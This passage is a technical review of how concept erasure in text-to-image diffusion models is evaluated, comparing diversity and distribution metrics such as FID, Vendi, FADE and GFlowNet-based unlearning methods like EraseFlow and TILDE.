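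For a single feature, the pooled variance is the variance between the prompts' averages plus the average variance within a prompt. Suppose these are 9 and 1, for a total of 10. If each prompt's images all collapse to that prompt's average, the pooled variance falls to 9 and FID is $(\sqrt{10}-\sqrt{9})^2$, or about 0.03. FID calculated for one prompt at a time would be 1. If each prompt's images instead collapse to one typical picture from their former range, the pooled variance stays near 10 and FID stays near zero.

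Real FID uses thousands of features, and 100 distinct pictures give a poor estimate of the features' covariance, which raises the score. This effect shrinks as the number of prompts grows, and the score alone can't show that repetition is the cause.

Adding a classifier to FID may not help. In *Evaluation Metrics for Conditional Image Generation*, Benny, Galanti and colleagues (2020) describe two datasets, each with two classes of points that form rings around the same centre. The rings have radii of 1 and 3 in one dataset and 1.5 and 2.5 in the other. A circle between the rings separates the classes perfectly in both datasets, and Benny and colleagues calculate an FID of zero between the datasets. They average standard deviations instead of variances, so the true FID is slightly above zero. Changing the 2.5 radius to about 2.78 makes it zero, and then neither FID nor the classifier's accuracy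 distinguishes the datasets.

Benny and colleagues calculate FID separately within each class and add a measure of the distance between class averages. The pooled FID can't exceed this sum, so a low pooled score doesn't guarantee that the classes match individually. In their simulations of mode collapse, these class-based measures were more sensitive than ordinary FID.

FID should still rise sharply in extreme cases, such as a model that draws the same meadow for every prompt. *Improving the Evaluation of Generative Models with Fuzzy Logic* (2020) found signs that FID responds when whole classes disappear, but also that a single number does not separate quality from diversity. FID also does not account for which prompt produced which image. If a model swapped its Monets and its Renoirs, the pool of images would be the same, and so would the score. *Text-Free Learning of a Natural Language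 Interface for Pretrained Face Generators* (2022) reports that methods that ignore the text can achieve a low FID.

### Measuring variety within a prompt

*Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026) calls generation collapsed when the images for a prompt stay too similar across different starting noises. It links some cases to memorised training data, so a few prompts may produce repetitive images even before unlearning. A test for lost variety therefore needs the original model's result for each prompt as a baseline.

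LPIPS is a common measure of how different two images look to a person. It passes both images through a trained image network and adds up the differences between the resulting internal features, using weights fitted to human judgements. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) lists it among its metrics for celebrity removal. Comparing images from before and after an edit shows how much the edit changed them, but measuring variety requires averaging LPIPS over pairs of images from the same model and prompt.

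*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) points out that such averages become less sensitive as variety grows. If all kinds of image are equally common and completely different from each other, two random images differ 50% of the time with two kinds and 75% with four. Going from 20 kinds to 40 raises the figure only from 95% to 97.5%.

Recall and coverage compare generated images with a reference set. Recall is the share of reference images that lie close to some generated image. Coverage counts how many reference images have a generated image within a neighbourhood drawn around them. The original model's images can serve as the reference for benign prompts, but the reference for the target's prompts has to leave out images of the target, or successful erasure will look like lost coverage.

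The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced, needs no reference. It starts from a table $K$ of similarities between all $n$ images, with 1 for identical images and 0 for completely different ones. If $\lambda_1,\ldots,\lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, then

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

The eigenvalues add up to 1, so they can be treated as probabilities, and the formula takes the exponential of their entropy. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) describes the result as an effective number of unique elements, which ranges from 1 when all the images are identical to $n$ when they have nothing in common. If the images fall into completely distinct kinds, the non-zero eigenvalues are each kind's share of the images.

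Applied to the earlier example of a prompt with five kinds of image, the measures give these results, assuming enough samples to find the rare kinds:

| Images from the prompt | Vendi score | Chance that two images differ | Coverage of the original concept-free images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.10 | 58% | 100% |
| Van Gogh removed, other proportions kept | 3.13 | 64% | 100% |
| 97% blank canvases, 1% of each other concept-free kind | 1.18 | 6% | 100% |
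| Only blank canvases | 1.00 | 0% | 5% |

Coverage doesn't reveal the collapse in the third row because a kind of image counts as present however rare it is. The Vendi score rises slightly after clean removal because the remaining kinds are more evenly balanced, so a small change in that score on the target's prompts doesn't indicate a problem.

The Vendi score also depends on the similarity measure. Eight different pictures with a similarity of 0.8 between every pair score only 2.2 out of a possible 8, so the score is useful mainly for comparing models using the same similarity measure and number of images. Meaningless images can also score highly if they are varied, which is one reason Friedman and Dieng recommend pairing the score with a measure of quality.

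Pooling also hides collapse when variety is measured with the Vendi score. If images from different prompts have nothing in common, the pooled score for 100 prompts is 100 times the geometric mean of the scores for each prompt. The pool scores 310 when each prompt has the original five-image distribution, and still scores 100 when each prompt gives one fixed image.

*Conditional Vendi Score* (Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues, 2024) separates these two sources of variety. It treats the pooled Vendi score as the product of a conditional score, which measures variety that the prompts don't explain, and a shared-information score, which measures the information that prompts and images share. In the collapsed example, the conditional score is 1 and the shared-information score is 100.

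One comparison used two sets of dog-and-bird images from DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image generator. The first set showed many breeds in response to similar prompts, and the second showed the same dog and bird in different scenes. The ordinary Vendi score was higher for the set with different scenes, while the conditional score was higher for the set with many breeds. The conditional score doesn't require repeated images from each prompt, but in an unlearning test it is easy to generate them and calculate an ordinary Vendi score for each prompt.

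### Comparing likelihoods with a retain-only model

None of these measures shows whether the edited model behaves as if it had never seen the target. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, propose FADE to test this. It adds the KL divergences in both directions between the retain-only model $p_r$ and the unlearned model $p_u$:

$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_r}\!\left[\log\frac{p_r(x\mid y)}{p_u(x\mid y)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_u}\!\left[\log\frac{p_u(x\mid y)}{p_r(x\mid y)}\right]$$

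The first term is large when the unlearned model rarely produces images that the retain-only model would produce, so it should rise when variety collapses. The second is large when the unlearned model produces images that the retain-only model wouldn't. A score of zero means the two distributions are identical.

Even with exact probabilities, the sum can't identify what went wrong. In the five-image example, suppose a retain-only model draws Van Goghs 1% of the time and keeps the original proportions among the rest. The original model, which has forgotten nothing, then has a FADE of 2.95. A model that draws blank canvases 99% of the time scores 7.10. But one that draws Impressionist paintings 90% of the time scores only 0.90, although its Vendi score is about 1.5 and the retain-only model's is 3.3. (Both narrowed models keep the retain-only proportions among their remaining images.)

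For diffusion models, Cho and colleagues estimate these likelihood ratios by adding noise to generated images, having both networks predict it, and comparing the networks' errors across 100 denoising steps. This assumes that the gap between a network's error and its true log-likelihood is about the same for both models. That assumption is reasonable for two models trained in the same way on nearly the same data, but less so for a model that unlearning has badly damaged.

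Cho and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the UnlearnCanvas images and removed Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh in separate runs. Their retain-only models never saw these three styles during fine-tuning. Averaging their results over the three styles gives:

| Model | Target style removed | Other styles still correct | FID | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain-only | 0.99 | 0.93 | 49.8 | 1.1 |
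| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.98 | 49.0 | 92.9 |
| Scissorhands | 0.87 | 0.55 | 100.9 | 169.0 |
| ESD | 1.00 | 0.76 | 66.1 | 188.9 |
| SalUn | 0.63 | 0.91 | 60.5 | 214.9 |
| EraseDiff | 0.99 | 0.71 | 75.4 | 334.7 |

The retain-only row compares two such models trained with different random seeds. All four unlearning methods moved the model further from the retain-only reference than it was before unlearning. When prompted for Van Gogh, the retain-only models consistently produced a recognisable but wrong style, with cool blue tones. ESD and EraseDiff produced pictures with no particular style, which could reveal that someone had erased Van Gogh.

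Whether that difference matters depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to hide that a model ever saw certain data needs it to behave like the retain-only model, but an artist who wants to stop imitations may be content with plain pictures. FADE doesn't account for the purpose, and the model that still draws Van Gogh every time gets a better score than any of the edited models.

Cho and colleagues also tested language models on questions about fictional authors, where they could calculate likelihoods directly. The benchmark's usual score compares the models on fixed reference answers and is best at zero. After gradient ascent on 1% of the data, it improved from −20.73 to −5.03, though the model could still repeat original answers word for word. On a larger forget set, gradient ascent made a model answer a question with one repeated word in all 100 attempts. FADE increased as this kind of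 unlearning continued. This is good evidence that FADE can respond to collapse in text, but the image experiments don't isolate collapse this way.

### FADE on TILDE's results

George and colleagues report FADE and FID for more methods, including meta-unlearning, which is designed to stop a model from relearning what it forgot. They calculate FID against the original model's images for the same prompts. These are their style results, ordered by FADE.

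| Method | Erasure | Related retention | FADE | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TILDE | 0.88 | 0.76 | 130 | 9.6 |
| UCE | 0.29 | 0.93 | 138 | 14.8 |
| Scissorhands | 0.80 | 0.17 | 150 | 171.3 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.86 | 0.72 | 152 | 7.3 |
| ESD-x | 0.70 | 0.71 | 200 | 9.5 |
| ESD-u | 0.55 | 0.81 | 254 | 10.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.32 | 0.85 | 287 | 6.8 |
| DUO | 0.56 | 0.49 | 358 | 9.0 |
| EraseFlow | 0.86 | 0.52 | 400 | 17.6 |
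| Meta-unlearning | 0.69 | 0.27 | 40,435 | 21.9 |
| MACE | 1.00 | 0.03 | 67,370 | 181.1 |

TILDE has the best FADE, but UCE comes second even though it removed the target style from only 29% of images. Scissorhands comes third, although it destroyed most neighbouring styles and has a very poor FID. A good FADE therefore isn't enough to show that unlearning succeeded. Cho and colleagues mainly calculated it from the target's prompts alone, which leaves out images of neighbouring styles.

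The FADE column averages Van Gogh, Picasso and Monet, while the accuracy columns average cartoon style, Van Gogh and Monet. This difference in targets doesn't explain the results for Scissorhands, whose related retention was 0.00 for Van Gogh and 0.26 for Monet. In the experiments by Cho and colleagues, Scissorhands also had the best FADE of the four methods and the worst retention and FID, all measured on the same targets.

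The table also gives no FADE for the model before unlearning, so TILDE's lead has no baseline. Cho and colleagues' unedited model averaged 93, which is better than TILDE's 130. This comparison is rough because the two papers trained different reference models, but 130 alone doesn't show that TILDE brought the model closer to the retain-only ideal.

FID also favours models that have changed little, since an unedited model would match the original almost perfectly. EraseDiff has the best FID here but removed the target from only 32% of images. DUO has a slightly better FID than TILDE, despite preserving far fewer neighbouring concepts.

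### Separating the two failures

Three measurements would be enough to distinguish the failures, if researchers make each one before and after the edit with the same guidance setting:

1. Erasure accuracy on target prompts that the training didn't use, including indirect ones.
2. Retention accuracy for each neighbouring concept separately, and for a set of unrelated concepts.
3. The Vendi score for each retained prompt, calculated on equal numbers of images that show what the prompt asks for.

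In the earlier formula, retention accuracy estimates $p(A_y\mid y)$, and the Vendi score summarises the variety in $p(x\mid y,A_y)$. If accuracy falls mainly on neighbours and the Vendi score stays steady, the edit has caused collateral damage. If accuracy stays steady and the Vendi score falls, the model has lost variety. When too few images match the prompt, as with the repeated meadow, the Vendi score has to be computed on all the images rather than only the matching ones. A value near 1 would then indicate repetition, and a high value would suggest varied but incorrect images.

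The eight images per prompt that George and colleagues generate are too few to detect the loss of rarer kinds. A kind that makes up 6% of a healthy model's images would still be missing from a set of eight 61% of the time, but from a set of 50 only 5% of the time. The roughly 10,000 images they already generate per model would cover 200 prompts with 50 images each.

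## Does aiming at a stated distribution avoid both failures?

An editor can also specify the distribution of images that the edited model should produce, and train the model towards it. A model that reached a well-chosen distribution would avoid both failures. TILDE is the most direct attempt at this. Its training method comes from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to produce each outcome with probability proportional to its reward.

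### Sampling in proportion to a reward

*Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced GFlowNets for problems such as designing molecules, where researchers want a varied batch of promising candidates, not just the best one.

A GFlowNet builds each outcome in steps and treats the possible steps as a network of pipes. The flow that reaches an outcome equals its reward, and everywhere else the flow in equals the flow out. Suppose three finished pictures have rewards of 6, 3 and 1. Sketch A can become either of the first two, and sketch B can only become the third. A flow of 9 passes through A and a flow of 1 through B, so the model chooses A 90% of the time. From A, it makes the first picture two thirds of the time. That picture therefore makes up 60% of the output, which is its share of the total reward.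 According to *Discovering Latent Graphs with GFlowNets for Diverse Conditional Image Generation* (2025), this conservation of flow keeps the probability of every viable path above zero.

Detailed balance expresses the rule for a single step from a state $s$ to a state $s'$:

$$F(s)\,P_F(s'\mid s) = F(s')\,P_B(s\mid s')$$

Here $F$ is the flow through a state, $P_F$ is the probability of stepping forward, and $P_B$ is the share of the flow at $s'$ that came from $s$. In a diffusion model, the states are partly denoised latents, $P_F$ is the learned denoising step, and $P_B$ is the fixed noising step.

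For unlearning, the reward alone would be a bad target. If every concept-free image had a reward of 1, random static would be as probable as a picture of a harbour. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets*, therefore multiply the reward by the original model's probability:

$$p(x) \propto p_{\text{pre}}(x)\,R(x)^{\beta}$$

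A KL penalty also leads to this tilted distribution when the reward is $\log R$ and $\beta = 1/\alpha$. The GFlowNet reaches it in a different way.

Standard GFlowNet training uses only the value of the reward, but Liu and colleagues also use its gradient. They take logarithms of the balance equation and differentiate with respect to the next latent, $z_{t-1}$. Subtracting the same equation for the original model removes the noising step, which both models share:

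$$\nabla\log P_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t) - \nabla\log P_{\text{pre}}(z_{t-1}\mid z_t) = \nabla\log \tilde F(z_{t-1})$$

where $\tilde F$ is the new flow divided by the original flow. The left side is the change in the denoising step, written as a difference between scores, which diffusion models already supply. A second network helps estimate the right side.

### Does it preserve variety?

Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 for aesthetic quality, using the 45 animal prompts from Black and colleagues' experiments. They measured variety by how widely the features of 64 generated images spread, and used FID to compare each prompt's images with the original model's. The results are averages over three runs of up to 200 updates:

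| Method | Aesthetic score | Variety | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.83 | 35.9 | 216 |
| DDPO | 6.68 | 33.0 | 312 |
| GFlowNet, reward alone as target | 7.73 | 15.9 | 595 |
| GFlowNet, tilted target | 7.20 | 19.4 | 1,065 |
| Gradient-based GFlowNet, tilted target | 7.90 | 29.7 | 317 |
| DRaFT-1 | 10.16 | 4.2 | 1,665 |

The gradient-based GFlowNet kept 83% of the original variety, while DRaFT-1, which differentiates through only the last denoising step, kept 12%. But DRaFT-1 also raised the aesthetic score twice as much as the GFlowNet did. The table uses the highest-scoring version of each model, where collapse is likely to be worst. DDPO kept more variety than the gradient-based GFlowNet but improved the score much less.

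Comparing variety at similar rewards is fairer. Liu and colleagues plotted variety against reward throughout training, and their method had the better trade-off. They also tuned models on a measure of human preference, where the final scores were closer. The gradient-based GFlowNet raised that score by 0.115 and reduced variety from 37.8 to 24.4, while DRaFT-1 raised it by 0.132 and reduced variety to 19.0. The GFlowNet still kept more variety, but its advantage was much smaller.

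The two GFlowNets without reward gradients also aimed at a stated distribution, yet they lost about half their variety. So a good target is not enough if training doesn't get close to it. The choice of target also matters, since raising $\beta$ sped up training but reduced variety. None of these experiments removed a concept.

### EraseFlow redirects whole denoising paths

Kusumba, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *EraseFlow*, applied GFlowNets to unlearning. They first used a reward for looking more like an anchor than like the target, but training with detailed balance became unstable and the model eventually collapsed. They then switched to trajectory balance, which checks a whole denoising path at once, and replaced the reward model with a constant reward $b$ for every path generated from the anchor prompt. For nudity, the anchor is "fully dressed". The loss is

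$$\Big(\log Z + \sum_t \log p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,c) - \log b - \sum_t \log q(z_t\mid z_{t-1})\Big)^2$$

The latents come from the anchor's path, but the model processes them with the target prompt $c$. The noising step is $q$, and $Z$ is a learned number that stands for the total reward.

Kusumba and colleagues prove that at zero loss, the target's prompt gives exactly the images that the anchor's prompt used to give, with all their variety. But the proof assumes that the original model, given the anchor prompt, is already in balance with the same constant reward, meaning that it produces images in proportion to their reward. Every image, including static, would then be equally likely. No useful image model meets this condition, so the result can hold only roughly, for images typical of the anchor.

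The experiments also suggest that training stops well before balance. At balance, the size of $b$ would make no difference, because $Z$ would adjust to cancel it. But erasure was poor when $\log b$ was 1 or less and much better between 2 and 3. A run lasts only 20 updates. For styles, it apparently uses the same anchor path throughout, which might pull the target's prompts towards one picture, but Kusumba and colleagues don't measure variety.

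The loss has no term for other prompts either, so preserving them depends on the short training. In Kusumba and colleagues' own tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, this seemed to work well. An attack that searches for wordings that recover nudity succeeded against EraseFlow 34% of the time, compared with 64% for DUO and 79% for ESD. On ordinary prompts, FID improved slightly, from 18.9 to 17.9, while the CLIP score fell from 26.4 to 25.7. After EraseFlow removed one celebrity, the retention score for other celebrities was 84.6, compared with 81.9 for MACE. After it removed five, the score was 71.8, compared with 82.6 for MACE, and EraseFlow also erased the five less completely. Kusumba and colleagues attribute this weakness to interference between similar faces.

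In a set of risky prompts, the share that still produced nudity depended heavily on the choice of anchor. It was 2.8% with "fully dressed", 44% with "a model wearing lingerie", and 51% with "a bowl of fruit".

### How TILDE defines its target

TILDE doesn't need an anchor. George and colleagues set a limit $\delta$ on how much evidence of the concept the images may contain on average. Among all the distributions within that limit, they choose the one closest to the original:

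$$\min_p\; \mathbb{E}_y\big[\text{KL}(p(\cdot\mid y)\,\Vert\,p_{\text{pre}}(\cdot\mid y))\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{y,x}[E(x)] \le \delta$$

where $E(x)$ is a penalty that grows with the evidence of the concept in image $x$. The solution is again a tilted distribution, this time with the factor $e^{-\beta E(x)}$. A tighter limit requires a larger $\beta$. If none of a prompt's images has a penalty, the prompt keeps its original distribution exactly. In principle, then, this target avoids both failures.

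To calculate the penalty, TILDE averages the CLIP similarity between the image and one or more short descriptions, such as "a photo of Pikachu". With $s$ for this average and $\tau$ for the threshold,

$$E(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s(x)\le\tau \\ \lambda\,\big(e^{k(s(x)-\tau)}-1\big) & \text{if } s(x)>\tau \end{cases}$$

The strength $\lambda$ takes the role of $\beta$. George and colleagues set $k$ to 10 and the threshold to 0.22 for characters, 0.21 for objects and 0.20 for styles. They try values of $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 5 and keep the smallest that erases the concept reliably. With $\lambda = 5$ and a threshold of 0.22, the probability of an image before rescaling is multiplied by 0.17 if it scores 0.25 and by 0.002 if it scores 0.30.

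### From finished images to denoising steps

The penalty $E$ applies to finished images, but the model has to change each denoising step. TILDE uses the gradient equation from Liu and colleagues, where $\tilde F$ for a half-finished image is now the average of $e^{-E}$ over all the pictures the original model might make from it. If nine in ten of those pictures show an obvious Pikachu and the rest have no penalty, $\tilde F$ is about 0.1. The edited model should favour steps that lead to a higher $\tilde F$.

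Calculating that average would mean finishing many pictures from every step. TILDE instead estimates its gradient from a one-step guess at the finished image, $\hat x$:

$$\nabla\log\tilde F(z_t) \approx -\bar\alpha_t\,\nabla E(\hat x(z_t)) + g_\phi(z_t,t)$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to zero when the latent is mostly noise, so unreliable early guesses have little effect. A small network, $g_\phi$, learns to correct errors in the guess.

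The original and edited denoising steps are both Gaussian with the same variance $\sigma_t^2$, so the gradient equation reduces to a difference between their means:

$$\frac{\mu_\theta(z_t)-\mu_{\text{pre}}(z_t)}{\sigma_t^2} = \nabla\log\tilde F(z_{t-1})$$

During training, the model generates images from the target's prompts, and the loss measures how far the two sides of the equation differ at five of the 50 denoising steps. The loss also includes a matching equation for gradients with respect to $z_t$. Training adjusts the low-rank add-on and $g_\phi$ together, over 1,000 batches of four prompts. When the guess scores below the threshold, the penalty's gradient is zero, so any change must come from $g_\phi$.

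### How much does TILDE preserve?

George and colleagues compared TILDE with ten other methods on twelve targets. Each cell below gives erasure followed by related retention:

| Targets | TILDE | DUO | Concept Ablation | EraseFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.97 / 0.72 | 0.91 / 0.76 | 0.61 / 0.91 | 0.82 / 0.53 |
| Characters and celebrities | 0.99 / 0.64 | 0.97 / 0.46 | 0.97 / 0.59 | 0.99 / 0.16 |
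| Styles | 0.88 / 0.76 | 0.56 / 0.49 | 0.86 / 0.72 | 0.86 / 0.52 |

TILDE's general retention was between 0.84 and 0.87, close to the original model's overall accuracy of 0.89. It still damaged neighbouring concepts, especially when it removed a character or celebrity. TILDE also removed Pikachu almost completely from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2 and 3, with retention of related concepts between 0.73 and 0.75.

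No other method did as well as TILDE across all three categories. For objects, DUO retained more neighbouring concepts but erased less. Its lead in retention depends on including dog, which the caption doesn't list among its four objects, though the reported averages match five objects with dog included. Without dog, both methods have a related retention of about 0.76, and TILDE erases more (0.98 compared with 0.93).

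On individual targets, TILDE's lead is less consistent. For six of the twelve, another method did at least as well on both measures:

| Target | TILDE | Other method |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.97 / 0.75 | DUO, 0.98 / 0.85 |
| Banana | 0.98 / 0.78 | DUO, 1.00 / 0.85 |
| Cat | 0.96 / 0.82 | DUO, 0.96 / 0.85 |
| Brad Pitt | 0.98 / 0.55 | Concept Ablation, 0.99 / 0.70 |
| Van Gogh | 0.95 / 0.75 | Concept Ablation, 0.95 / 0.81 |
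| Cartoon style | 0.82 / 0.80 | ESD-x, 0.89 / 0.80 |

Comparing TILDE with the best of ten rivals, chosen after seeing the results, favours the rivals, and each of these methods did badly on other targets. DUO removed cartoon style from only 23% of images, and Concept Ablation removed cats from only 33%. By contrast, TILDE worked reasonably well on every target. But the results don't show that a stated distribution always preserves neighbours better than an anchor or preference training.

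### Can we trust the weaker results?

Some of the other methods did much worse in George and colleagues' tests than in earlier ones. EraseFlow's related retention was 0.06 for Brad Pitt and 0.08 for Lionel Messi, whereas Kusumba and colleagues reported a retention score of 84.6 after removing one celebrity. The tests use different base models, prompts and measures, and George and colleagues deliberately chose close neighbours. They don't report which anchors they used, and EraseFlow is so sensitive to its anchor that a poor choice could also explain much of the gap.

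MACE's results differ even more. After it removed Brad Pitt, Messi or Mickey Mouse, related retention was 0.00 and general retention was at most 0.02. Kusumba and colleagues compared EraseFlow with MACE using the setup from MACE's own paper, and there MACE scored 81.9 for retention after removing one celebrity and 74.3 after removing 100. This gap strengthens the earlier suspicion that MACE ran here with unsuitable settings. The failed ESD-x run on Pikachu also lowers that method's average related retention for characters from 0.30 to 0.23.

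These problems exaggerate TILDE's lead over those methods, though they don't change its own scores. The comparisons with DUO and Concept Ablation are more informative because neither method breaks down in this way.

George and colleagues don't report any score for variety within a prompt, so their claim that TILDE avoids mode collapse is largely untested. One result on the banana prompts is a reason to check it. DUO and TILDE both removed bananas almost completely, but DUO's images had a CLIP score of 29.4 against those prompts and TILDE's had 22.6. TILDE may have lost more of the rest of the scene, although DUO's images might contain something that CLIP scores as banana-like.

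### The threshold protects the neighbours

The clearest evidence about why TILDE works comes from removing its threshold, so that every image receives some penalty. George and colleagues tested this on Pikachu:

| Version | Erasure | Related retention | General retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| TILDE | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| No threshold | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| Detailed balance without gradients | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
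| Without the residual form | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Without $g_\phi$ | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

The version without a threshold also aimed at a tilted distribution, and it damaged neighbours severely, as the graded reward did in the earlier example with five kinds of image. Aiming at a stated distribution therefore protects Squirtle only if the distribution itself preserves Squirtle, which here depends on the threshold.

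As George and colleagues raised the threshold from a low value to 0.22, retention improved and erasure fell only slightly. Above 0.22, erasure dropped sharply. A threshold may not be enough by itself, since the DDPO run described earlier used the same penalty and still lost most unrelated images.

The gradients mattered mainly for erasure, which fell to 0.40 without them. The residual form, which expresses the edit as a change from the original model, made little difference in this test. Each version removed only one concept, so gaps of two or three percentage points may be chance.

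Adding ordinary prompts to the training also helped. Related retention rose from 0.76 to 0.82 with prompts for unrelated things and to 0.84 with prompts for neighbouring concepts, while erasure stayed at 0.98 or above. Unrelated prompts alone produced most of the gain, which suggests that part of the damage is general drift in the shared weights. The result for neighbouring prompts may be slightly too high, because the test prompts were new but could name neighbours that the model had trained on.

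### What the correctness theorem assumes

George and colleagues prove that an edited model samples from the tilted distribution if it meets four conditions. At every step, its probability divided by the original model's must equal $\tilde F(z_{t-1})/\tilde F(z_t)$. For finished images, $\tilde F$ must be proportional to $e^{-E}$. Both models must start from the same random noise, and $\tilde F$ must be equal for all starting noises. Multiplying the ratios along a path cancels every intermediate $\tilde F$ and leaves only the values at the two ends.

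The last condition is needed because TILDE, unlike ELEGANT, doesn't learn a new distribution for the starting noise. Suppose there are only two equally likely starting noises. One leads to a concept-free image 10% of the time and the other 90% of the time. If the penalty completely excludes the concept, 10% of the images in the tilted distribution should come from the first noise and 90% from the second, but TILDE will take half from each. It is reasonable to assume that the starting noise makes no difference if the random noise added during sampling largely erases its influence.

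George and colleagues point out that even zero training loss would not guarantee the ratio condition. Matching gradients with respect to $z_{t-1}$ leaves an unknown term that can depend on $z_t$. Liu and colleagues claim that zero loss is sufficient, but they require it for both sets of gradients and for the finished image. Also matching the gradients with respect to $z_t$ reduces the unknown term to a constant.

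However, TILDE generally can't reach zero loss. In its equation for the means, the left side depends only on $z_t$ and the right side only on $z_{t-1}$. Each denoising step adds random noise, so many different values of $z_{t-1}$ can follow the same $z_t$. The equation can hold for all of them only if the gradient of $\log\tilde F$ is the same everywhere, but then the edit would shift every latent in the same way, whether or not it was becoming an image of Pikachu. When the steps are very small, $z_{t-1}$ stays close to $z_t$ and the equation can nearly hold. George and colleagues don't measure how closely it holds for their 50-step sampler.

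The theorem also applies to each prompt separately, while TILDE's default training uses only prompts for the target concept. As with the KL penalty, nothing then directly protects images for other prompts, such as "Squirtle". Wang and colleagues' argument about overlapping activations is relevant because defining a target distribution over images doesn't ensure that the network can change its output for one prompt without disturbing its output for another.

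High erasure isn't evidence that the model has reached the stated target, because that target may still include the concept. If the original model draws Pikachu 95% of the time, and those images score 0.30 while the rest have no penalty, the tilted distribution still contains 4% Pikachus with $\lambda = 5$ and 85% with $\lambda = 1$. A direct test would be to generate many images from the original model, resample them in proportion to $e^{-E}$, and compare them with the edited model's images for the same prompt.

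### When the penalty misjudges a neighbour

Even perfect training can't protect a neighbouring concept if the penalty meant for the target also applies to its images. George and colleagues usually set the threshold so that 90% to 95% of benign images fall below it. The other 5% to 10% are penalised too, and they are likely the benign images that most resemble the target.

The penalty's effect on a prompt depends on how much the scores of its images vary. If every image for "an Impressionist harbour" has the same score, rescaling the probabilities cancels the penalty. If instead 90% of the images are convincingly Impressionist and score 0.25 for Van Gogh, while 10% are plain photographs that score 0.15, then with the style threshold of 0.20 and $\lambda = 5$, the share of Impressionist images falls from 90% to 26%. A model that matched TILDE's target perfectly would then show the collateral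 damage that the method is meant to prevent.

George and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a reliable measure of the concept. Where CLIP is too crude, they suggest combining several vision-language models or using specialised classifiers. A better measure could replace CLIP without changing the training method, but it would have to distinguish the target concept from its closest neighbours.
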